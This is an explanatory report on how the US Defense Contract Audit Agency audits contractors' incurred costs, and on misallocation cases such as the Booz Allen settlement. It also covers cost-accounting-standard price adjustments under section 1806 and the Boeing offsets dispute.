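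**Selection.** DCAA then rates the submission's risk based on the amount of money, known weaknesses in the contractor's systems, earlier audits, and any specific concern that a contracting officer or the audit team has raised. It audits high-risk submissions above $1 billion every year. It samples between 0.5 and 10 percent of low-risk submissions up to $99 million, depending on their size. If the radar plant were rated low-risk every year, it could expect an audit at most about once a decade. At the 0.5 percent rate, a company would be audited once every 200 years on average.

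DCAA adopted this approach because it could not keep up with its incurred cost audits. At the end of fiscal year 2011, more than 20,000 were outstanding, some for submissions dating from 1996. It had largely cleared the backlog by the end of 2018, and its officials give much of the credit to sampling, which cut the number of audits it had to do. In January 2020 the agency cut the number again by raising the threshold for a compulsory yearly audit of high-risk submissions from $250 million to $1 billion.

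In fiscal year 2024, DCAA issued 530 incurred cost audit reports covering $193 billion. It also issued memorandums, which it uses to close low-risk submissions without an audit; there were 3,058 of these, covering another $63 billion. Most of the money therefore still goes through a full audit, but most contractors do not, and the main check on them is the chance of being selected for one.

**Reconciliation.** Suppose a contracting officer has raised doubts about the radar plant's labor charges, and DCAA selects its submission for audit. The auditors first check that the claim agrees with the plant's accounts. The ledger shows total costs of $170 million, and the plant claims $78.2 million as the Air Force's share, so the airline's share should be $91.8 million. If the plant's records show only $88 million for the airline, it has either left out some costs or counted $3.8 million twice. Auditors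 also compare recorded labor with the payroll, and the overhead pools and allocation bases with those in the plant's Disclosure Statement.

**Time sheets and floor checks.** Reconciliation cannot reveal a false time sheet, because a false entry passes through the payroll, the ledger and the claim just as a true one does. Auditors therefore carry out floor checks, in which they arrive unannounced with a list of employees, find them at their workplaces, ask what they are working on, and compare the answers with the time records. They have to do this while the work is under way, because they cannot observe it after the year's submission arrives.

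Even a modest labor mischarge can be worth finding, because indirect costs are added to it. Suppose the plant charges the Air Force for $100,000 of assembly labor on the airline's panels. If assembly overhead is 50 cents per labor dollar, the false entry adds $50,000 of overhead. General and administrative expense, at $20 million on a base of $150 million, adds another $20,000, so the Air Force pays $170,000 for work it did not receive.

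A floor check works well when the auditor can see what a machinist is cutting, but less well for an engineer, whose drawing may look the same whether she charges her time to the airline's contract or to independent research. The auditor can confirm that she was at work and that her description of her work matches her time sheet, but the right project number depends on contract terms and project descriptions, as in the Newport News and ATK cases.

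**Sampling transactions.** The plant may have tens of thousands of purchases, too many to check them all, so auditors test the large or unusual ones and draw a sample of the rest. If 5 percent of the transactions were wrong, the chance that 59 drawn at random would all be right is 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 4.8 percent. An auditor who finds 59 clean transactions can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. The calculation assumes that the auditor drew the sample from all the transactions and found no errors in it. With three errors, the auditor would need a sample of about 150 to reach the same conclusion.

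An invoice proves only that the plant bought something. For each transaction in the sample, the auditor also has to check whether the purchase was needed for the contract, whether its price was reasonable and whether the purchasing rules allow the cost.

**Findings and report.** The auditors discuss their draft findings with the contractor, which can produce missing documents or dispute the reasoning. They then send the contracting officer a report with their opinion on the claim. GAO reported that incurred cost audits took an average of 188 days in fiscal year 2023. In fiscal years 2020 to 2023, DCAA's own staff completed 1,427 audits that were subject to the one-year limit, and all but one met it. A quarter of the staff's audits were exempt from the limit, about half of them because they covered headquarters offices.

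DCAA has since cut the hours it spends on incurred cost audits by 25 percent, by removing steps it considers redundant. By its own assessment, quality has not suffered.

### The same audit by private accountants

Congress ordered the department in 2017 to use private accounting firms for some incurred cost audits, partly to clear the backlog. The firms must be free of conflicts of interest, follow government auditing standards and sign nondisclosure agreements. They may not use what they learn to compete for contracts. DCAA had nearly cleared the backlog before the first firm started work in 2019, but it kept the program to free its own auditors for riskier work.

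GAO examined the results for fiscal years 2020 to 2023, when private firms completed 485 of 2,408 incurred cost audits. The yearly averages differed greatly:

| | DCAA's own auditors | Private accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Incurred cost audits per year | 481 | 121 |
| Estimated cost of each audit | $384,731 | $45,257 |
| Estimated savings for each dollar spent | $2.38 | $0.35 |

The savings are overcharges that the government and the contractor agreed on after the audit. GAO warned against comparing the two columns directly, because DCAA gives private firms the smaller and simpler submissions and keeps the major defense companies' submissions. A low-risk contractor may have few overcharges. DCAA's figure also includes the cost of deciding whether submissions are adequate and which ones to audit, which private firms do not do. Nobody has had both groups audit the same submission, which would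 be the fair test.

Staff at the private accounting firms and DCAA officials told GAO that some contractors were reluctant to give the firms data. All five firms in GAO's sample of 57 audits had asked for more time at some point, though each final report arrived by the agreed date. DCAA had planned to give private firms 200 audits a year from 2021, but they never completed more than 136 in a year. GAO recommended that DCAA formally assess the program's future, and the Defense Department promised Congress a plan by April 30, 2026.

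The Defense Department Inspector General's *Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non‑Federal Auditors* (2025) assessed the quality of 16 of the 369 audits that private firms had completed by September 2022. Eleven did not fully comply with government auditing standards. In eight of these, the firm had too little evidence for its conclusions, and in four it had not drawn a good enough sample.

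Some of the failures were basic. One firm approved $1.4 million of equipment rentals based on invoices and accounting entries that did not show whether the two contracts charged had needed the equipment. Another accepted $92 million of direct labor as reasonable after checking that someone had approved the time sheets. That approval does not show whether the pay was reasonable, which the firm could have tested by comparing the rates with a salary survey.

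A third firm tested 59 transactions, a sample size that was sufficient only if it found no errors. It found three but did not enlarge the sample, although its own method required it to. The firm also knew that DCAA had previously questioned $2.7 million because workers lacked the qualifications their contract required, but it did not ask the contractor whether it had corrected the problem or test whether the problem remained. Another firm drew its sample of computing costs from the $1.9 million charged to the three largest contracts, although the contractor had claimed $5 million.

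The Inspector General said that the firms may have failed to question up to $940 million in unallowable costs. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of overcharging, because it is the total value of the accounts with weak evidence. The evaluators looked for audits that examined high costs and questioned little rather than sampling at random, so the finding that 11 of the 16 fell short should not be projected onto all 369. But the 16 included at least one audit from each of the nine firms and covered 35 percent of the costs the program had examined.

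DCAA rejected all the recommendations. It argued that the evaluators had reviewed only 4.3 percent of the audits and found fault with only 1.7 percent of the working papers. It also said that the audits were low-risk and that closer supervision would cost more and drive away small accounting firms. It fully defended five of the eight audits with too little evidence and conceded only that the firms could have documented the other three better.

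The percentage of working papers is a weak defense, because DCAA gave the Inspector General no support for the figure, and several hundred sound papers do not support a conclusion if the one it depends on is missing. The point about cost is stronger, because a $45,000 audit of a low-risk company cannot include everything that a $385,000 audit does. But the main recommendations were inexpensive. The Inspector General wanted firms to submit their sampling plans before starting the detailed work, and DCAA's reviewers to add questions about auditing standards to their checklists.

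DCAA's existing checklists had missed the problems. The agency's representatives identified no breach of auditing standards in any of the 16 audits, and they told the evaluators that DCAA's contracts with the firms did not authorize them to look for any. Six of these audits were also in GAO's sample, where the lowest score DCAA gave for meeting the contract's requirements was 96 percent. Yet at least one of the six must have been among the 11 that the Inspector General found deficient. The checklists covered things like arithmetic, grammar and distribution, and a report can pass all of these checks without enough evidence behind it. Under the September 2026 plan to accept outside accountants' certificates of contractors' business systems, someone will also have to check those accountants' work, including the evidence behind it.

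### Reading the ledgers directly

In a memorandum signed on August 18, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg called for an automated way to collect cost data from contractors' financial systems without site visits (Jamison, 2026, *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems*). The Defense Department would use application programming interfaces, which let one program request data from another, to connect to the software in which companies record their purchases, payroll and accounts.

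In the same memorandum, Feinberg told buyers to seek actual costs in negotiations worth $10 million or more and asked for "full transparency" from the main contractor and every tier of suppliers. Off-the-shelf goods are exempt, but other commercial products are not. According to Federal News Network's *Three initiatives causing industry new concerns about DoD acquisition reforms* (2026), Feinberg wrote that thousands of cost reports on major programs were overdue, which left the department unable to judge which programs were worth the money.

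So far this is an instruction to explore an idea. National Law Review's *Pentagon Directs Broader Contractor Cost and Pricing Transparency* notes that the memorandum changes no statute, regulation or existing contract and does not require immediate or unrestricted access to contractors' systems. The memorandum also leaves open how the link would work and who would pay for it. Jamison wrote that John Ferrari, a retired Army major general, suggested the system might only standardize how companies report costs.

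The Aerospace Industries Association still objected that disclosing costs at every tier could add years to purchases and create new barriers to delivering equipment, though it offered no estimate. Trey Hodgkins, a consultant to defense companies, told Federal News Network that commercial suppliers from the second tier to as far down as the seventh would not want to share cost data with anyone, and that linking government software to their systems raised privacy and security concerns. He also said the department had no contract rights to the data it would be asking for. That objection is the strongest, because without the audit-and-records clause a commercial supplier can refuse, and the department can only buy elsewhere or accept the price.

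Where the department has audit rights, a direct link could improve some of DCAA's work. Auditors could reconcile a claim with the ledger during the year instead of long afterward, and they could draw samples from all transactions, which would have prevented the mistake over the $5 million of computing costs. If the machinist who charged his morning to the radar contract had spent it on the airline's panels, the link would give auditors the false entry sooner but would not show them that it was false.

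The September memorandum draws on the August one, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting*, but it also limits audits. Officials are to base audits on risk and avoid repeating work already done unless there are signs of fraud or material misstatement. They are also not to require new accounting systems or special data formats, MeriTalk reported. But software that reads the ledgers of thousands of companies needs the data in a common format, so either the companies will have to convert their records or the department will have to build a translator for each system.

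## Recurring findings of misallocated costs

A genuine cost can reach the wrong contract in five common ways. A contractor can:

- put costs of its commercial business into a pool that government contracts share;
- charge labor to a contract that the employee did not work on;
- charge the same kind of cost both directly and indirectly;
- leave unallowable costs in a pool;
- keep an allocation base after the work has changed and the base no longer fits it.

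### Booz Allen's shared pools

In July 2023 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton agreed to pay $377,453,150 to settle claims that it had charged government contracts for costs of its commercial and international business. The firm had separated its commercial consulting from its government work in 2008 and returned to the commercial market in 2011.

A new line of business needs managers, offices and salespeople before it has many customers. Suppose a firm spends $900 million a year on direct labor for government contracts and $10 million for a new commercial line, whose managers and salespeople cost $30 million. If the firm puts the $30 million into a pool shared by all its contracts and allocates it in proportion to direct labor, the commercial contracts bear about $330,000 and the government contracts about $29.7 million. If the new line had its own pool, its contracts would bear the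 full $30 million. Sharing a pool therefore helps a new business most in its early years, when it is likely to be losing money.

According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, Booz Allen similarly mixed indirect costs of its commercial and international businesses with those of its government business. The government said that some of these costs did not belong on its contracts at all, and that it bore a disproportionate share of others because the pools were mixed, contrary to CAS 418. Further indirect charges, such as fringe benefits and general and administrative expense, were added to these costs. The firm also allegedly moved employees and work for commercial customers between its "Responsibility Centers" in ways that distorted the pools, used the resulting rates to price new government contracts, and described its methods misleadingly in its Disclosure Statements.

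The agreement covers the ten years from April 2011 to March 2021. The total payment was 1.8 times the restitution of $209.7 million, which averages about $21 million a year. By 2023 the firm's annual revenue was $9.3 billion. An overcharge of $21 million a year would be hard to spot by comparing the firm's total costs from one year to the next.

The Star Tribune's *How a whistleblower says Booz Allen Hamilton defrauded the government* (2023) recounts the complaint of Sarah Feinberg, who joined a finance team at the firm in the spring of 2015. Within months she had concluded that the commercial business was losing tens of millions of dollars a year, and that the firm covered the losses by putting government and commercial work in combined "cost bands." She warned her boss by email in October 2015. Three days after he replied, she alleges, a senior manager told her that federal auditors were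 "too stupid" to work out what the firm was doing. By her account, the chief financial officer said in July 2016 that he would devote no more resources to the issue.

Feinberg resigned within three weeks and sued in September under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and share in what it recovers. She received $69.8 million, or 18.5 percent of the settlement. Government auditors came in later. According to DCAA's *Auditors Contribute to $377.45 Million Settlement* (2023), they reviewed the accounting records, built the model of the government's losses and advised the negotiators on the standards.

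Booz Allen (2023) gives a different account, saying that the company disclosed its practices to the government every year, that the government provisionally approved its billing, and that outside experts repeatedly advised it that the practices were lawful. When the Justice Department opened its investigation in June 2017, the government had not finished auditing the years since the firm's return to commercial work, so no auditor had objected. The investigation then suspended the ordinary audits, and the disputed amounts kept growing.

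The point about late audits is credible, since DCAA was still working through its backlog of incurred cost audits in those years. Legal proceedings have also delayed audits in other cases. In fiscal year 2024, DCAA had 15 overdue audits of a single unnamed contractor, covering about $19.5 billion. It attributed all 15 delays to litigation, and two of the audits were of submissions it had received in 2012.

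The argument from disclosure is weaker, because the government can accept a Disclosure Statement without approving the methods it describes. The government also alleged that Booz Allen's statements were misleading.

Booz Allen denied the allegations and admitted no liability, and no court ruled on them. The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation in 2021 without bringing charges. The firm says that decision resolved the core of Feinberg's lawsuit, but a civil claim requires less proof than a criminal charge, and the civil investigation continued for two more years. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the firm had already set aside $350 million for the case. Its chief executive said the investigation concerned "highly technical elements" of its accounting.

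The true overcharge remains uncertain. Feinberg estimated it at nearly $250 million by 2016, which is more than the restitution for all ten years. A Justice Department official, speaking anonymously, said that the settlement reflected what the government could have proved at trial. Even after six years of investigation, the settlement had to identify commercial costs by criteria in a spreadsheet that the two sides had exchanged.

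Orrick's *Booz Allen FCA Settlement* (2023), a law firm's bulletin, advises contractors to guard against even the appearance of mixing costs. CAS 418 is less strict and allows a mixed cost pool if separate pools would give nearly the same result. But a contractor can only show this by calculating the result both ways, which requires tracking commercial costs separately. Booz Allen changed its accounting in April 2021, and the settlement leaves the government free to challenge the new practices.

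### Labor, double charges, unallowable costs and outdated bases

Labor is easy to charge to the wrong place because the record of an hour's work begins with the employee's own entry. In one documented case, Newport News Shipbuilding told its staff to charge the detailed design of tankers to the company's own research, although it had already sold the tankers. Most wrong entries are made without such an instruction. Suppose 400 engineers each record one hour a week against the wrong contract, for 48 weeks at $70 an hour. The errors come to about $1.3 million a year. If they fall equally on a government contract that reimburses costs and another customer's contract, they nearly cancel out. If they all fall on the government contract, the government pays the whole $1.3 million, plus the overhead on it.

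The Booz Allen allegations describe a subtler way to misplace labor costs. Even when an employee's time sheet is accurate, the unit she belongs to can determine which pool receives the cost of her training, desk and idle time. A firm can therefore change the government's bill by moving her to another unit, without anyone making a false entry.

GAO's 1970 study reported the double charge that CAS 402 forbids. The mistake can begin with a sensible decision. A company might charge a full-time buyer directly to the contract that needs her but leave its other buyers in the overhead pool, so the contract pays for her and for a share of the others.

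DCAA reported that contractors deleted $4.2 billion in unallowable costs from 1,229 of their yearly cost submissions in fiscal year 2024. Some contractors removed costs they knew were unallowable because they expected an audit, and others agreed to delete costs after an auditor questioned them. In fiscal year 2025 the figure was $3.8 billion. CohnReznick's *Why DCAA’s FY 2025 Report to Congress matters to federal contractors* says companies removed these costs before audits began, and concludes that careful internal review is the cheapest protection. However, DCAA's 2024 description also includes deletions made after auditors raised questions, so the 2025 figure may include some of these too.

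These costs are hard to keep out of pools because accounts usually sort spending by type, while the purchasing rules often allow or disallow a cost based on its purpose. A company's legal department may pay the same hourly fee for reviewing a lease and for defending a fraud claim. The Booz Allen settlement makes the firm's costs of investigating, defending and settling the case unallowable. Otherwise, the firm could have billed the government through a pool for part of the cost of answering the government's complaint. The firm had 90 days to identify and repay any of these unallowable costs it had already billed to the government.

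An allocation base can go out of date even if the contractor never changes its accounting. The plant that makes radar housings and control panels divides its $20 million of assembly overhead by labor. The Air Force's contract accounts for a quarter of the assembly labor, so it bears $5 million. Suppose robots then take over half of the assembly work on the airline's panels. The Air Force's share of the remaining labor rises to 40 percent, so under the same disclosed method it bears $8 million, although it uses no more of the department's services than before. The pool now also includes the cost of the robots, which work only for the airline.

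Sikorsky chose an allocation base to avoid a distortion, then spent years defending it against the government. Companies that keep an old base may face less trouble than those that try to correct it, even when the correction is fair.

### Honest choices, poor records and motives

Some findings are disagreements, often in good faith, about which cost pool or allocation base to use when the standards leave the choice open. Better records would not end these disputes, because both sides usually accept the figures and disagree about how to divide them.

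Other findings come from weak timekeeping. Prompt daily entries and clear project descriptions would prevent many of these errors, but would take some working time.

The incentive to charge costs to the customer who repays them can lead to overcharging that nobody planned, because employees correct mistakes that hurt the company sooner than mistakes that help it. But some cases do involve a plan. The Department of Justice alleged in a criminal complaint that defendants at the Louis Berger Group, which had contracts for reconstruction in Afghanistan and Iraq, falsified cost data and overhead rates between 2000 and 2006, costing the government tens of millions of dollars. Much of the dispute in the Booz Allen case, by contrast, was about how to allocate costs the company had actually incurred.

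Auditors can look to the direction of the errors for a clue to which of these causes produced them, since they cannot tell from the amounts. Careless entries should sometimes favor the government, so a long run of errors that all favor the contractor suggests a motive, though a badly designed system could have the same effect.

### Misallocation and defective pricing

Many of the government's other claims against contractors concern prices rather than how costs are divided. Defective pricing occurs when a contractor negotiates a price without giving the government the current, accurate and complete cost data that the law requires for certain contracts. Suppose the radar plant tells the Air Force that the alloy for a new fixed-price contract will cost $30 million, although it already holds a supplier's offer at $27 million. The Air Force may pay $3 million too much, even though the plant charges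 all the alloy to the right contract.

| | Misallocation | Defective pricing |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A real cost reached the wrong contract | The government negotiated from faulty data |
| When it happens | While the contractor records and bills its costs | Before the two sides agree on the price |
| What an auditor compares | Charges with the work that caused them | Data the contractor submitted with data it had |

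In a typical small case from September 2025, DCAA's Carolina office recommended price reductions of $2.9 million because a subcontractor that processed military health claims had submitted defective data, according to DCAA.

A 2026 settlement concerned simple overcharging rather than misallocated costs. The Department of Justice alleged that companies linked to the shipyard supplier W International had overcharged for weld tables in a project funded partly by the Navy and the Air Force. A former employee brought this case too and received $1.86 million.

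Mondaq's *Target Acquired*, a survey of enforcement against defense contractors up to August 2025, found that recent cases centered on cybersecurity and pricing. It counted at least four multimillion-dollar settlements over cybersecurity that year, as well as large settlements and a criminal conviction tied to pricing. Neither category depends on how a company divides its shared costs. Fraud cases are a poor guide to how often misallocation happens, because a misleading statement about a supplier's offer is much easier to prove than a knowing misallocation.

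If a contractor's overhead rate includes commercial costs, the rate inflates both its bills under existing contracts and its estimates for new ones. The government accused Booz Allen of both. Misallocation can therefore raise the price of a fixed-price contract when the two sides negotiate that price from the contractor's rates.

### What the totals count

DCAA reported $15.9 billion of audit exceptions in fiscal year 2024 and, according to Reynolds's *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*, more than $18.8 billion in fiscal year 2025. An exception is a cost or practice that an auditor reports as breaking law, regulation or contract terms. Contracting officers accept only about half of these exceptions by dollar value.

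| Type of audit | Examined, 2024 ($ billion) | Exceptions, 2024 ($ billion) | Exceptions as share of amount examined, 2024 | Exceptions, 2025 ($ billion, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed prices for contracts | 125.4 | 9.3 | 7.4% | 10 |
| Business systems, CAS compliance and defective pricing | 161.5 | 3.5 | 2.2% | 3.7 |
| Claims and terminated contracts | 57.2 | 2.3 | 4.0% | 3.4 |
| Incurred costs | 255.7 | 0.8 | 0.3% | 1 |
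| **Total** | **599.8** | **15.9** | **2.7%** | **18.8** |

The 2025 breakdown comes from DCAA, whose rounded figures add up to about $18.1 billion.

Nearly three-fifths of the 2024 exceptions concern prices that contractors had proposed, usually before the government had signed anything. In a September 2025 audit, DCAA questioned $92 million of a $2.1 billion proposal for a land system, none of which the government had paid yet. The auditors may have thought the contractor had overestimated its labor hours or materials, which would make the proposal too high without misallocating any cost.

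Estimates make up $3.3 billion of the 2024 total. When auditors report that a time-recording system is unreliable or that a practice breaks one of the standards, DCAA assigns the finding an estimated financial effect rather than a list of overcharges. For some violations the calculation is fairly direct. If the radar plant divided all its overhead by machine hours, the Air Force would pay $36 million instead of the $29 million it would pay under two separate pools, so the effect is $7 million a year. When a system lets employees fill in their time sheets a month late, there is no second figure to compare, because nobody knows what accurate time sheets would have shown.

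The estimates make up over 90 percent of the exceptions in their row of the table. Without them, the 2024 total would be about $12.6 billion. They also added $133 billion to the amount DCAA counts as examined, which makes comparisons with earlier years misleading. HKA's *DCAA Releases Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* puts the amount examined at about $254 billion in 2023 and $599.8 billion in 2024. From 2024 to 2025, the amount examined rose by 31 percent and the exceptions by 18 percent. Exceptions therefore fell slightly as a share of the money examined, so the larger total is not evidence that contractors' accounting got worse.

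### The rate of error

The incurred cost row comes closest to measuring misallocation, because those audits examine costs that contractors have actually charged. Its 0.3 percent rate is low partly because the $255.7 billion includes almost $63 billion that DCAA closed by memorandum without an audit, and partly because the exceptions leave out $4.2 billion that contractors deleted from their submissions. With the deletions added back, questionable costs come to about $5 billion, or nearly 2 percent of the $255.7 billion. This figure still mixes costs charged to the wrong contract with costs that no contract should have borne, because DCAA sorts its exceptions by type of audit and not by type of error.

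DCAA concentrates on high-risk contractors, so the share of costs it questions is probably higher than it would be across all contractors. But audits also miss some errors, which lowers the rate, and they are least likely to find a false time sheet or a badly chosen pool that the contractor describes plausibly. The totals may also count the same work more than once, since auditors can examine a contract's proposed cost in one year and its actual cost in another.

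The Booz Allen case shows how much the totals can miss. According to the firm, when the investigation began in 2017, DCAA had not completed its audits of the years since 2011. Those audits would therefore have added nothing to DCAA's exceptions while, by the government's account, the firm was overcharging it by millions of dollars a year.

DCAA audits a sample of low-risk submissions each year, but its published totals combine those audits with the high-risk ones. If it chose the sample at random and published the results separately, anyone could estimate the error rate among low-risk submissions.

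## How a finding becomes a price adjustment, a dispute or a fraud case

An audit finding does not change what the government pays until a contracting officer acts on it. If DCAA questions an item in a yearly claim, such as an invoice for equipment the contract did not need, the officer can refuse to reimburse it when the government and the contractor settle the year's costs. A finding about an accounting method takes longer to resolve because the method affects many bills on many contracts.

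Suppose auditors report that the plant making radar housings has allocated all its overhead by machine hours, which breaks CAS 418 and overcharges the Air Force by $7 million a year. The contracting officer first decides whether she agrees with the auditors. If she does, she notifies the plant, which can accept the finding or argue against it, and then she rules on compliance. If she rules against the plant, it must correct its method and calculate how much the error cost the government across all the plant's covered contracts, a calculation known as the cost impact.

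One officer negotiates the adjustment for every agency that buys from the plant, according to SamSearch, a vendor that summarizes the purchasing rules. The officer can reduce fixed prices, disallow costs on cost-reimbursement contracts, or both. Where practical, the officer divides the adjustment among the agencies in proportion to their shares of the cost impact.

The plant also owes interest. The U.S. Code's *Contract price adjustment* sets the rate by reference to the tax code, and interest runs from the time of the excess payments until the government is fully repaid. If the plant overcharged $7 million a year for three years and repaid it at the end, simple interest at an assumed 7 percent would add about $2.2 million to the $21 million. A contractor that disputes a finding for a decade can therefore owe much more than the original overcharge.

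### Required, unilateral and desirable changes

A cost impact can also arise when a contractor switches from one lawful accounting method to another, even if nobody has broken a rule. The consequences depend on why it switched.

A required change is one the contractor must make to comply with the standards. If the pump factory wins its first fully covered contract and has to split its overhead pool, the government adjusts the prices of the affected contracts to reflect the new method, and may end up paying more. A unilateral change is a move from one compliant practice to another that the contractor, in the words of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, "elects to make". The government pays no aggregate increased costs for it. A desirable change is also voluntary, but the contracting officer has found that it benefits the government or at least does it no harm, so the ban on increased costs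 does not apply.

How the officer classifies an accounting change can determine who pays the whole cost increase. Suppose the pump factory installs meters on its machines and starts charging electricity by measured use, which adds $200,000 a year to the Navy's bill. If the officer accepts that the more accurate method is desirable, the Navy can pay the $200,000. Otherwise the factory absorbs it.

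A contractor must describe a unilateral change 60 days before making it, according to Redstone GCI's *Cost Accounting Standards (CAS) Cost Impacts May Include Prior Fixed Price Contracts* (2026). It then submits either a rough or a detailed estimate of the cost impact. The Code of Federal Regulations requires even the rough estimate to give separate figures for fixed-price contracts and "flexibly-priced" ones, whose price depends on cost, and to break them down by agency.

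The 2026 rescissions did not end these duties. Contractors must still give notice when they change a practice that GAAP now governs, and the government may be able to recover increased costs in more cases than before, according to Redstone GCI's *Cost Accounting Standards Board (CASB) Makes Progress on Conforming CAS to GAAP*. The Board exempted changes directly tied to the rescission of CAS 408, the standard on paid leave, according to Crowell & Moring's *CAS Board Publishes Final Rule Rescinding CAS 404, 408, 409, and 411*.

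### Five million dollars or nine

Suppose the radar plant also makes antennas for the Army under a sole-source contract, at a fixed price negotiated from the plant's cost estimates. The plant spends $40 million a year on engineering support and decides to divide that cost by a different base, which also complies with the standards.

| Engineering support charged to each customer ($ million) | Old method | New method | Change |
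|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force (repays costs) | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Army (fixed price) | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Airline (fixed price) | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| **Total** | **40** | **40** | **0** |

The Air Force now pays $5 million more. The Army pays the same price, but the plant charges $4 million less in costs to the Army contract, so its recorded profit there rises by $4 million. Under the government's traditional reading, both amounts are harm and the plant owes $9 million. The Board's interpretation of the law, reprinted by Redstone GCI, supports this reading by treating "a profit enlarged beyond that in the contemplation of the parties" as an increased cost.

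The Air Force's $5 million is reasonable if the plant should have kept the old method, and the Army's $4 million if it should have used the new one when the two sides set the price. The plant cannot have done both for the same costs. The government would pay $32 million toward engineering support under the old method and $33 million under the new one, applied from the start. It actually pays $37 million, so recovering $9 million would leave it paying $28 million, less than under either method. About $4 million of the plant's costs would then be charged to no customer. Recovering $5 million returns the government to the $32 million it would have paid if nothing had changed.

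The larger figure is easier to defend if two unrelated costs moved. One change might shift $5 million of software costs from the airline to the Air Force, while another shifts $4 million of testing costs from the Army to the airline. The table would look the same, but the government could insist on the old method for software and the new one for testing. It would still pay $28 million, and the other $12 million would go to the airline's contract. A contractor would object that the government was picking the better method for each cost, but every cost would be assigned to a contract.

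DCAA's guidance depends on this difference, so the agency would not automatically choose $9 million. Auditors "should confirm" whether the change moved the same costs from fixed-price to flexibly priced contracts, according to Redstone GCI's *DCAA Finally Takes a Step in the Right Direction*. The consultancy objects that DCAA starts by assuming the costs may not be the same. In the radar plant's case they are the same, because the plant changed the base for one pool, so the sound figure is $5 million.

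### What section 1806 changes

In December 2025 Congress largely settled the argument for the future. Section 1806, which also set the $35 million floor, excludes from the government's recovery any contract, or part of one, that is firm fixed-price or whose price cannot be adjusted for costs. In the example, the government would recover $5 million whether or not the same costs moved.

Financial Executives International, an association of chief financial officers and other finance executives, had backed the exclusion while the bill was in draft. In *CGB Responds to Draft FY26 NDAA Section 1824*, it accepted that the government needs protection from costs that contractors shift onto cost-reimbursement contracts, and from paying the same cost twice. It argued that leaving out fixed-price contracts would greatly simplify the calculation, and that the present method discourages companies from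 updating their accounting systems. The example supports the association on double payment, since the $5 million already covers it.

The exclusion does not always favor contractors, though.

| Effect of a change on recorded costs ($ million) | Harm if fixed-price contracts count | Harm if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force +5, Army −4 | 9, or 5 if the same costs moved | 5 |
| Air Force +5, Army +4 | 1 | 5 |
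| Air Force unchanged, Army −4 | 4 | 0 |

In the second row, the plant moves $9 million from the airline to its military customers. The Army's price does not rise, so the plant absorbs the $4 million shifted to the Army's contract. Older rules let the plant subtract that amount from the Air Force's $5 million. The Defense Department's 2023 guidance already departed from those rules, according to HKA's *DoD Guidance on Cost Impact Calculations for Unilateral CAP Changes*. Section 1806 also keeps an older limit, under which the government may not recover more than its aggregate increased cost "as defined by the Board." Depending on that definition, a contractor could still argue that it owes only $1 million.

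In the third row, the plant keeps the whole benefit. This is the exclusion's main cost to the government, although no customer pays more than before. If the plant was already planning the change when it negotiated the Army's price and did not disclose it, the law on defective pricing may still apply.

The drafting leaves two more questions open. The exclusion applies to "such changes in cost accounting practices," and the preceding sentence in the U.S. Code ends by referring to changes that a contractor knew about and failed to disclose. Read literally, the new protection might cover only contractors that hid changes, which Congress is very unlikely to have intended. The text also mentions only changes of practice, while Redstone GCI takes it to cover violations of the standards too. The radar plant's machine hours violated CAS 418, so that difference could determine whether fixed-price contracts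 count in its case.

The Cost Accounting Standards Board left price adjustments out of its September 2026 rule on thresholds. It said they were complex enough to need separate notice and comment, and it has opened a case for them. The Board has also considered moving the cost impact rules from the acquisition regulation into its own regulations, according to PolicyRisk's *Cost Board Plans Meetings to Simplify Gov Contract Rules* (2026), a summary of a Board notice.

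Until a new rule is issued, contractors must deal with a statute and contract clauses that differ. The clauses in existing contracts still require them to include fixed-price work, and changes to clauses are rarely retroactive. Redstone GCI's John Shire, a former senior DCAA official, expects the government to insist that the old clauses apply to old contracts. A contractor could reply that the statute limits the government's recovery regardless of the older clauses. Reynolds notes that DCAA will have less influence over this question after January 1, 2028, when section 1806 bars it from serving on the Board.

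### Offsets and the Boeing case

Companies often change several practices at once, for example after a merger. Suppose the radar plant makes three unilateral changes in one year. Two add $3 million and $2 million to the Air Force's costs, and the third saves it $4 million. The net increase is $1 million, but the government has maintained that a contracting officer may combine changes only if each one raises costs. On that view, the plant would owe $5 million and the Air Force would keep the $4 million saving.

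This also makes the work harder, because a contractor must measure each change separately to prove whether it raised or lowered the government's costs. Steen (2026), in *2026 Changes in Procurement Policies Leave Defense Contractors Dealing with Government Symptoms*, calls this task an administrative nightmare. With offsets, the contractor could compare the year's costs under all the old methods with those under all the new ones.

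In 2011 Boeing changed several cost accounting practices at the same time, and according to Boeing the changes together saved the government money. The contracting officer followed the acquisition regulation, counted only the changes that raised costs, and demanded about $1 million plus interest. Boeing sued, arguing that the regulation conflicted with the statute's limit on recovery.

A formal dispute starts when the two sides cannot agree and the contracting officer issues a final decision. The contractor can then appeal, normally within 90 days, to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal of specialist judges within the Defense Department, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. The Federal Circuit hears appeals from both.

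Boeing chose the Court of Federal Claims and lost at first because it had signed contracts without objecting to the regulation. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in *Boeing Co. v. United States* (2020), reasoning that an objection would have been futile because the officials signing the contracts had no power to set the regulation aside. It sent the case back without deciding whether the ban on offsets was lawful. In January 2026 Steen described offsets as still in dispute.

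Section 1806 gives contractors most of what Boeing wanted. For contracts whose price depends on costs, the government may recover no more than the net increase from all changes made in the same fiscal year. The radar plant would owe $1 million. If it made the money-saving change one month into the next fiscal year, it would owe $5 million. Companies therefore now have a reason to make changes that save the government money in the same fiscal year as changes that raise its costs.

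### How many findings survive

Contracting officers' decisions are the closest thing to a regular check on DCAA's work. A finding counts as sustained to the extent the officer accepts it, and DCAA publishes the results by dollar value.

| Findings settled in fiscal year 2024 | Questioned ($ billion) | Sustained ($ billion) | Share sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incurred costs | 3.04 | 0.96 | 31.4% |
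| Proposed prices | 4.39 | 2.54 | 57.9% |
| Business systems, CAS compliance and defective pricing | 3.77 | 2.01 | 53.2% |
| Claims and terminated contracts | 0.81 | 0.37 | 45.4% |
| **Total** | **12.02** | **5.88** | **48.9%** |

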